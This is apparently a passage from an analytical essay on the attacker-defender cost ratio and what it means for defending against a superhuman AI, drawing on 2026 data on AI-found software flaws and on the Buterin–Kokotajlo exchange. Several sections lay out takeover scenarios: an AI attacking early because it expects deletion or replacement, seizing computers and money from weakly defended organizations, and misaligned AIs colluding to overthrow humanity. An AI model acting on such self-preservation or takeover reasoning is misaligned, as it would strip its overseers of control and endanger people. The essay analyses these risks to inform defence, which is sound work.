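These models assume that defenders respond sensibly to danger. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that many organizations don't. These "trailing-edge organizations," as it calls them, run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install fixes. A UK government survey found that only 32 percent of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent used two-factor authentication.

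Equifax, an American credit agency, shows how this can go wrong even in a large company. In March 2017 it learned of a serious flaw in software it used and began installing the fix almost immediately, but it missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax didn't notice for 76 days. An internal audit had already found that its process for installing fixes was deficient.

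Many weaker organizations have been safe mainly because skilled attackers were scarce. If an attack would bring in $5,000 but take $20,000 worth of an expert's time, nobody launches it. If AI can do the work for $200, somebody probably will. The organization's defenses haven't changed, but it is now worth attacking. The paper predicts that such organizations will raise their spending mostly after an attack has hurt them.

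Early in a conflict, a superhuman AI with a few stolen servers could take computers and money from thousands of badly defended organizations instead of starting with the best-defended targets. The cost ratio for attacking those organizations may therefore determine how fast the AI grows.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI has clearly made software flaws cheaper to find, but good cost figures are rare. One comes from a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished in August 2025. The finalists' AI systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organizers had planted and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Costs are harder to estimate for real flaws, because someone has to confirm that each one matters and get the fix to users.

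In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organizations found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within weeks. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

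Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model rated as serious. About 91 percent were real flaws, and 62 percent were as serious as the model had rated them.

Repairs went much more slowly. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14 percent. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The share fixed was low partly because many of the reports were recent.

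Later counts suggest that time was not the only problem. They come from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws.

| Date in 2026 | Findings in open-source software | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| May | 23,019 | 75, counting serious flaws only |
| About five months after the launch | 26,153 | 202 in Anthropic's public ledger, 421 on its dashboard |
| Early November | 37,966 | 217 in the ledger |

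The middle row is from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), which notes that Anthropic's own totals don't agree. Among the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 percent as serious and the maintainers only 51.3 percent. The November figures are from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but recorded only 15 more fixes.

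These numbers almost certainly undercount the repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, argues that part of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a misreading of Anthropic's figures, and that outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Companies seem to fix their own code faster. Anthropic says customers of its security tool fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a less capable model. But the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that Anthropic won't release the details, and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

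*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of software flaws made public in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, more than twice the total for 2025. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to install fixes. Outages then hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation authority and others, apparently in part because of rushed fixes.

All this suggests that AI has so far cut the cost of finding flaws much more than the cost of fixing them. Suppose that before AI, each side paid $10,000 to find a flaw. The attacker then paid $5,000 to turn it into an attack and the defender paid $5,000 to fix it, so the ratio was 1. If AI cuts every cost except that of the fix to $100, the attacker pays $200, the defender pays $5,100, and the ratio falls to about 0.04. Huntley and Shives had already suggested in *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace* that fixing flaws probably costs more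 than exploiting them, even when both sides find them equally easily.

The ratio would recover if fixing became cheap too. The DARPA contest suggests that AI can write many of the fixes. Checking those fixes and deciding which reports deserve attention are separate jobs. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

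Even a good fix protects only those who install it, and it can help attackers find the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves defenders less time.

However, a count of flaws is weak evidence about Y by itself. VulnCheck knows of only two cases in which attackers used any of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. Defenders may have fixed the rest in time, or most of them may never have been much use to an attacker, in which case fixing them all would hardly have raised the attacker's costs.

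### From matched tools to a far superior attacker

In most of this evidence, attackers and defenders had similar tools. When defenders had an advantage, it was because Anthropic gave them Mythos Preview before releasing a model like it to the public. A superhuman attacker would reverse that advantage.

As with HAWK, a successful attack by today's AI sets an upper limit on what a far more capable AI would have to spend, at least until the defender fixes the problem, but failed attacks don't set a lower limit.

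Mozilla's experience with Firefox hints at how quickly a better model can increase the number of flaws found. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. If most of the 271 were already in version 148, a defender who relied on the older model had missed about nine-tenths of what an attacker with the newer one could have found. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the effect of the model alone could be smaller. But the difference in ability between these two models is tiny compared with the difference between either of them and a superhuman AI.

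The models' numbers for the attacker's skill are the least likely to hold for a superhuman AI. They include the chance of getting past a layer of defense, the chance of avoiding notice and the speed of finding flaws. Tests with current AI can't show how high any of these could go for a superhuman attacker. The numbers for the defenders' delays are much more likely to hold. A company that takes two weeks to install a fix will take two weeks whoever is attacking, though a faster attacker can do more in that time.

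A better test for saturation would be to run each new model on code that the previous model had searched and people had repaired. The rise in Anthropic's findings from 23,019 to 37,966 doesn't show whether defenders are near saturation, because it could come from scanning more projects. If each new model kept finding hundreds of serious flaws in the same repaired code, defenders would be far from saturation. If the number fell toward zero over several generations of models, the code might be close to safe from attackers slightly better than the newest model, though a much better attacker could still find flaws that every model had missed.

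## The argument that vast asymmetry makes the balance irrelevant

Working on the cost ratio may seem pointless when the attacker is this much better than the defenders. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* outlines what it calls the "standard" argument, in which an AI becomes vastly more intelligent than humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined such an AI designing better AI, hacking into software all over the world, manipulating people and quickly getting rich. It would be far ahead in power and skill, so a better defense might only reduce what it had left after winning.

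Step by step, the case against the ratio goes like this:

1. An attacker succeeds if its power multiplied by its skill is at least as large as the cost ratio.
2. A superhuman AI's power and skill will grow without any practical limit.
3. Humans can raise the cost ratio only so far.
4. The defenders will have no comparable AI.
5. Therefore, changing the cost ratio will not change the outcome.

It doesn't quite follow that the balance is irrelevant. If the AI's advantage keeps growing and the ratio can't, the AI will eventually be strong enough to win whatever humans do. But until then, a ratio more favorable to defenders might stop it from winning, and the premises leave open how long that period lasts.

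### Attackers that can't wait, and attackers with something to lose

An AI might have to attack before it is far ahead. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an AI expecting its developers to delete it could sensibly attempt a takeover that will probably fail. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom the post quotes, makes a similar point about a model that knows its developer will replace it within months. An AI could also attack too early because it overestimates its chances.

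Suppose an AI like this has 5 percent of the defenders' resources and a skill of 100. Its resources times its skill is 5, so it wins if the cost ratio is 3 and loses if the ratio is 30. The argument that the ratio is irrelevant is much stronger for an AI that can wait.

A patient AI may have more to lose, though, so even a small drop in its chance of winning could deter it. In the ratio form of a contest, making the defenses ten times as good lowered the chance of winning for an attacker with a 1,000:1 spending advantage from 99.7 percent to 97.1 percent. If the AI expects to get 98 percent of what it wants peacefully, all of it if an attack succeeds, and nothing if an attack fails, that drop is enough to make holding back the better choice. Buterin makes a less extreme version of this argument in his reply to *AI 2027*. He thinks a high chance that an attack would at least partly fail could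 deter an AI that already has a powerful position in the world.

This only works if the AI believes its position is safe. If it thinks humans will take that position away, or if it wants something they would never let it have, the extra risk won't stop it.

### How much time a better ratio buys

A better ratio can also delay a patient attacker. If the AI's resources double every T months relative to the defenders', and its skill stays the same, then making the ratio k times as high delays its victory by

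delay = T × log₂(k)

A tenfold improvement in the ratio delays the point at which the AI can win by 3.3 doublings, or about 20 months if the doubling time T is 6 months. The delay is the same whether the ratio rises from 3 to 30 or from 300 to 3,000, and it doesn't depend on the AI's initial strength, as long as the AI can't already win.

The value of the delay depends on what the defenders can do with it. The last column of this table assumes that they have a 5 percent chance each month of discovering the AI's plans and shutting it down.

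| Time for the AI's relative resources to double | Delay from a tenfold better ratio | Chance of stopping the AI during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 40 months | 87% |
| 6 months | 20 months | 64% |
| 3 months | 10 months | 40% |
| 1 month | 3.3 months | 16% |

In the first three rows, the better ratio greatly affects whether humans survive, even though the AI would eventually win if nobody stopped it. If the defenders can do nothing useful with the extra time, they are only defeated later.

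The defenders also have to finish the improvement in time. Suppose the AI starts with a tenth of their resources and equal skill, and the cost ratio is 3. To win, it must increase its resources 30-fold, which takes 29 months if they double every six months. A program that raises the ratio to 30 within two years would delay the AI's victory by another 20 months, but one that takes three years would finish after the AI had already won.

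T measures growth relative to the defenders, so it depends on their growth as well as the AI's. If the AI's resources double every six months and the defenders' double every 12, the AI's relative resources double only every 12 months, and a tenfold better ratio gives the defenders 40 more months. If both grow at the same rate, the AI's relative resources stay constant. Buterin made this point about competing AIs in his interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that the ratios of power between them don't change when they all grow exponentially at the same rate.

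Buterin contrasted this with growth that is faster than exponential, where even a small lead widens. For example, suppose two AIs each take 12 months to double the first time and half as long for each later doubling, and one is a month ahead. At the start the leader is only 4 percent larger. After 23 months it is twice as large, and about three days before the end of month 24 it is 11 times as large. He thought the worst case was a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100, because whoever made it first could use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else.

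A better ratio also helps defenders less when the attacker's growth is faster than exponential. An AI on the leader's path, facing defenders who don't grow, becomes 30 times as large after 23.2 months and 300 times as large after 23.9. A tenfold better ratio therefore gives the defenders about three more weeks, compared with 20 months under steady growth.

But doublings can't keep getting shorter forever. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research group Forethought, studies AI that improves itself and emphasizes how long each round of improvement physically takes. A period of faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when that time can't shrink further. If no doubling in the example can take less than a month, the tenfold better ratio again adds 3.3 months.

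There are limits to size as well as speed. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of energy, and roughly 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. An AI that captured all of that sunlight would have more than 8,000 times the energy humanity uses today. No known way of protecting a city forces an attacker to spend anywhere near 8,000 times as much as the defender, so the AI wouldn't need an unlimited advantage to win.

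To get that far ahead, though, the AI would have to cover the planet with solar panels. In *AI 2027*, it builds over the prairies and the icecaps with the approval of governments that trust it. If governments refused, it would have to take the land by force while it was still much weaker. A thousandfold advantage may therefore result from earlier contests in which the cost ratio still mattered, including contests over computers, factories and political influence.

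### Is there a ceiling on the ratio?

Some defenses have no obvious limit. A defender can make a key as hard to guess as they like by making it longer, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think some defenders could reach saturation, where the cost ratio has no finite value. But when the attacker can choose among several routes, the overall ratio can't be higher than the ratio for the most weakly defended one.

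The human body may well be the defenders' weakest point. Rob Wiblin suggested to Buterin that contests between machines might favor defense, or at least be neutral, because the defender can change a machine's code as soon as someone finds a flaw. Nobody can rewrite human biology that way, so defenders have to work around any flaw an AI finds in it, for example with a vaccine that trains an immune system they only partly understand.

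Buterin answered that machines should stand between people and the dangers they face. His example was software for managing cryptocurrency. Early versions did whatever the user approved, but some newer ones block known scam sites, warn about unfamiliar recipients and simulate a payment before sending it. An AI assistant could do the same for everything a person reads online. Wiblin agreed this could work for information but doubted it would work as well for diseases.

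Buterin saw possible major advances in both attack and defense for diseases. Sensors tuned to a known virus could easily detect a slightly modified version, but a completely new pathogen would be much harder to detect. Very good air cleaning might limit how fast any airborne disease could spread, while advanced nanotechnology might get past that limit. He also mentioned uploading, or copying a person's mind onto a computer, so that someone who died could be restarted from a backup. The human body would then no longer be the weakest point, but people would be exposed to whatever can attack computers.

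The overall ratio therefore seems likely to have a ceiling, at least while people have bodies, but nobody knows how high that ceiling is. A higher ceiling means a longer delay. With six-month doublings, an AI takes about five years longer to outgrow a ceiling of 10,000 than one of 10.

The defenders could also keep raising the ratio as the threat grows, because it makes sense to spend more on stopping a more dangerous weapon. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* compares fears about new weapons to predictions that civilization would collapse as oil ran out. The forecasters accounted for rising prices but ignored the substitutes that high prices would make worthwhile. Similarly, accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance, and the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass.

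This is a good reason not to extrapolate from the weapon alone, but defenders can't spend more than they have. A government can afford almost any price to protect one president because that protection is a tiny part of its budget. If all of humanity is under attack, it can spend at most everything it owns, and its defense may cost more than that.

### Temporary advantages

Tabarrok offered other evidence that defenders generally keep up, besides the lack of a long-run trend in war deaths. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, which gave criminals and terrorists enormous power, yet cyberattacks still endanger only a small part of the online economy. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. He argued that anyone who expects AI to be different needs a lot of evidence.

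His cyber evidence doesn't show that the balance stayed the same. People put valuable things online only when they think they can protect them, so losses can stay small even if the balance changes a great deal. In the Second World War, teams of skilled codebreakers could read messages that a major power had encrypted. Today, anyone can download free software whose encryption no government is known to be able to break. Without this huge shift toward defense, there might have been far less online for criminals to steal. If a shift toward offense had kept banks and shops off the internet, losses to hackers could also have been small.

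There is also a selection effect. If some past shift toward offense had destroyed civilization, nobody would be around to draw the graph.

O'Keefe accepted that the long-run pattern showed an interesting kind of stability, but thought it was mostly irrelevant. An AI attempting a takeover needs a large enough advantage only once, for long enough to make its victory permanent. History has many examples of one society conquering or wiping out another, and it doesn't help the losers if the conqueror's weapons become less effective a century later. An attacker that expects its advantage to fade also has a reason to use it quickly.

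O'Keefe suggested looking at territory instead of deaths. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land. He was 99 percent sure that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1 percent. He also thought the worst wars were getting deadlier, but largely gave up this argument after a reader replied that a slight rise in such erratic data can't establish a trend.

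A simple calculation supports his main point. If each year carries a 1 percent chance of a lapse in defense serious enough to allow permanent conquest, and a capable attacker is always waiting, the chance of at least one such lapse in a century is 63 percent. The average cost ratio over the century could still favor the defender.

Readers commenting on *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* discussed why foxes don't eat all the rabbits. When rabbits become scarce, foxes starve or stop breeding, and the rabbits recover. But this works partly because the countryside is large and has places to hide. In a sealed jar of plants and insects, local extinctions are common. An AI that could search the whole planet might make Earth more like the jar by leaving people nowhere to hide.

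The AI's advantage has to last at least as long as its attack. If the AI needs a year to turn a new weapon into permanent control, and the defenders can copy or counter the weapon in six months, the AI may lose its advantage halfway through. So the argument that the balance is irrelevant depends heavily on whether the defenders have an AI that can respond in time.

### The exchange over *AI 2027*

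In July 2025, Buterin and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether vast asymmetry makes the balance irrelevant. Buterin objected that the version of *AI 2027* that ends in extinction gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. Yet the same scenario has doctors curing cancer and even aging by 2029. Buterin did not dispute how soon such an AI might arrive.

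Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can surely put sensors and air filters in buildings. Similarly, he argued that people shouldn't have to face a superhuman persuader alone, because each could have a slightly weaker AI check the persuader's claims. Giving everyone such an assistant within a few years would be hard, but it might be enough to give them to the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions.

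Kokotajlo replied that the scenario doesn't contradict itself. He imagined the leading companies spending 2028 buying up, merging with or crushing their competitors. Humanity gets many amazing technologies, but almost all of them come from AIs working toward the same misaligned goals. Humanity doesn't have the slightly weaker AI that Buterin wanted on its side. DeepCent's AI might be strong enough, but it is also misaligned, and American leaders wouldn't trust it.

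Kokotajlo also didn't think that good defenses against hacking and disease would be enough. Even if France had a power grid and networks that no superintelligence could hack, it would still have to beat an army of robots and drones built by both the United States and China. Those two economies together are already about 15 times the size of France's. If both sides committed everything and were equally skilled, France would need a cost ratio above 15 to hold out, and a much higher one once robots were building the factories. He conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the quick, clean victory in the scenario.

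Buterin and Kokotajlo also disagreed about what kind of defense to build. Buterin preferred protecting potential victims, which he called "armor the sheep", to hunting down attackers, since a powerful AI could take over a system built for hunting. Kokotajlo agreed that armor is better where it works, but argued that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because nobody can wear body armor all day. He thought superintelligence was similar, and that the world might survive some weaker AIs being misaligned but needed the most powerful ones to be trustworthy.

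Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, doubted that defenders would build what they needed even if they could. He asked why, if defensive AI reliably stays ahead, nobody had already built one that could talk people out of delusions brought on by chatbots. The lack of such an AI is fair evidence that companies don't automatically build defenses before the harm occurs, but weaker evidence about what governments would do if they thought everyone's life was at stake.

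Lukas Finnveden, another participant, considered Buterin's hope that separate local authorities would run physical security. He doubted that police forces with AI could resist a national military with AI. A government might divide its military among AIs from different companies, but if all of them were misaligned, they might agree to overthrow humanity and share what they took.

Tom Davidson asked why AIs plotting a coup would make that deal with each other and not with humans. A single AI that changed sides could expose the rest. Humans also have courts and contracts that make their promises more believable, whereas the AIs would have little reason to trust one another. A small share of the world's resources might be enough to win an AI over if it valued each additional share much less than the first.

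Finnveden liked the idea of offering such deals but didn't expect it to prevent a takeover reliably. Even if a large enough offer would work, he thought humans were less than 50 percent likely to make it. He also thought that once AIs became capable enough, humans could no longer judge which AI was telling the truth about the others. Thane Ruthenis went further, arguing that ordinary humans can't make a real deal with a superintelligence because they have no way to enforce it.

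If Finnveden is right, having several strong AIs doesn't guarantee that any would side with the defenders. If nine of ten equally powerful AIs joined the attack, the defenders would have one AI against nine even if the tenth were loyal.

### What a six-month lag means

Whether Kokotajlo or Davidson is right about a six-month lag depends largely on how fast both sides are growing. If their resources double every T months and the defenders follow the same path six months later, the attacker's power is 2^(6/T) times the defenders'. The figures in the table are for sides that are equally skilled and commit all their resources.

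| Time for both sides' resources to double | Attacker's power after a six-month lead | Outcome at a ratio of 3 | Outcome at a ratio of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | Defense holds | Defense holds |
| 6 months | 2 | Defense holds | Defense holds |
| 3 months | 4 | Attacker wins | Defense holds |
| 1 month | 64 | Attacker wins | Attacker wins |

Davidson expects construction to take years, which suggests that the first two rows apply. If an AI could improve itself fast enough to double its effective strength every month, the last row would fit better. A tenfold better ratio changes the outcome only in the third row.

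Kokotajlo said he would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. Even if power doubled every month, a three-month lead would make the attacker only 8 times as powerful as the defender, so a ratio of 30 would be enough for the defender. But at least one of those companies would need a trustworthy AI. He expected that making one would take longer than three months, so the careful company would fall behind the careless ones.

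The table also leaves out skill. An AI six months ahead of another could understand a new kind of weapon that the other doesn't, and the other might not be able to make up for that with any reasonable number of extra factories.

### Whether good AI could stop bad AI

Even a trustworthy AI with no lag might be at a disadvantage. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, was pessimistic about whether good artificial general intelligences (AGIs) could protect the world from bad ones. Attacking may be easier than defending, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. It may be necessary to stop anyone from creating a bad AGI.

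A defensive AI that obeys the law can't break into a suspicious data center without permission, and its owners may be reluctant to turn farmland into drone factories to counter a threat they aren't sure exists. An attacking AI has neither problem. If the two are equally capable but humans let the defensive one use only a tenth of its resources, the attacker in effect has ten times the defenders' power. The cost ratio would have to be ten times more favorable to defense to make up for the humans' caution.

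Byrnes didn't expect better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society to solve these problems. He thought only drastic options might work, such as forcibly preventing everyone from building AGI or relying on friendly AGIs that humans could not correct. He thought it unlikely that anyone responsible would carry them out, and feared disaster if they did so imperfectly. An AGI that humans can't correct might defend them well, but it would be another attacker if its builders had misjudged it.

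Whether the defenders can get a comparable AI depends partly on how fast technology spreads. RAND, an American research organization, describes two views of what happens when one country builds AGI first. In the first view, rivals invest and imitate until the lead disappears, as with most earlier technologies. In the second, AGI lets the leader make its position permanent.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) supports the first view. It finds that, under the current approach to building AI, the performance of the best systems and "meek" ones trained on a fixed budget could converge. Diminishing returns might cause this. Suppose every tenfold increase in computing power removes a quarter of a model's avoidable errors. A leader with 100 times a follower's computing power would then make 56 percent as many of these errors. If computing became 1,000 times cheaper for both, the follower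 would have 42 percent of its original errors left and the leader would have 24 percent of that same number. The gap would shrink from 44 percentage points to 18.

Even if the two models perform similarly, a leader with 100 times the computers can run 100 times as many copies, so it may still be much more powerful than the follower. And in a close contest, the few problems that only the better model can solve might decide the outcome.

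*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a LessWrong post, argues that stopping technology from spreading would take a large, coordinated effort. A leader that stopped trading to protect its secrets would also give up some of the growth from trade. One commenter disagreed, because leaks and spying happen at human speed. If a country were advancing 100 times as fast as normal and its secrets took six months to get out, its rivals would be copying technology that was 50 years out of date by normal standards.

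There is therefore much stronger reason to expect defenders to have a comparable AI if progress is gradual. Gradual progress also lengthens the delay that a better ratio provides, and both points weaken the case against the ratio.

### Three meanings of "irrelevant"

People who call the ratio irrelevant may mean that it is undefined, that nobody can know it, or that the attacker's advantage outweighs it. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

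The ratio is undefined if nobody has specified the attacker, the defender and the attacker's goal, or if the defender has spent nothing. The attacker's strength doesn't affect whether the ratio is defined. As long as the analyst specifies the AI's goal, the ratio is as well defined for an AI with a million times humanity's resources as it is for a small country.

The cost ratio can be well defined and still unknowable, because the AI's cheapest method of attack may be one that nobody has thought of. That makes it hard to say how safe the defenders are, but their choices can still affect the outcome.

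The step-by-step argument at the start supports only the claim that the attacker's advantage outweighs the ratio. It compares the AI's strength with the ratio, so the ratio must be defined. It also assumes that the ratio has a ceiling, which must be known at least roughly. Someone who thinks the ratio is meaningless or could take any value can't consistently use this argument.

If an attacker can and will wait until it is strong enough, improving the balance from 3 to 30 changes who wins only if the attacker's power times its skill ends up between those two numbers. If the defenders are sure the AI will reach at least 1,000, and they can't deter it or use the extra time before it attacks, the improvement doesn't help them.

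They can rarely be that sure. If they think the final figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 100,000, with each factor of ten equally likely, there is a one in six chance that it falls between 3 and 30. An improvement with a one in six chance of saving everyone would be worth an enormous amount of money.
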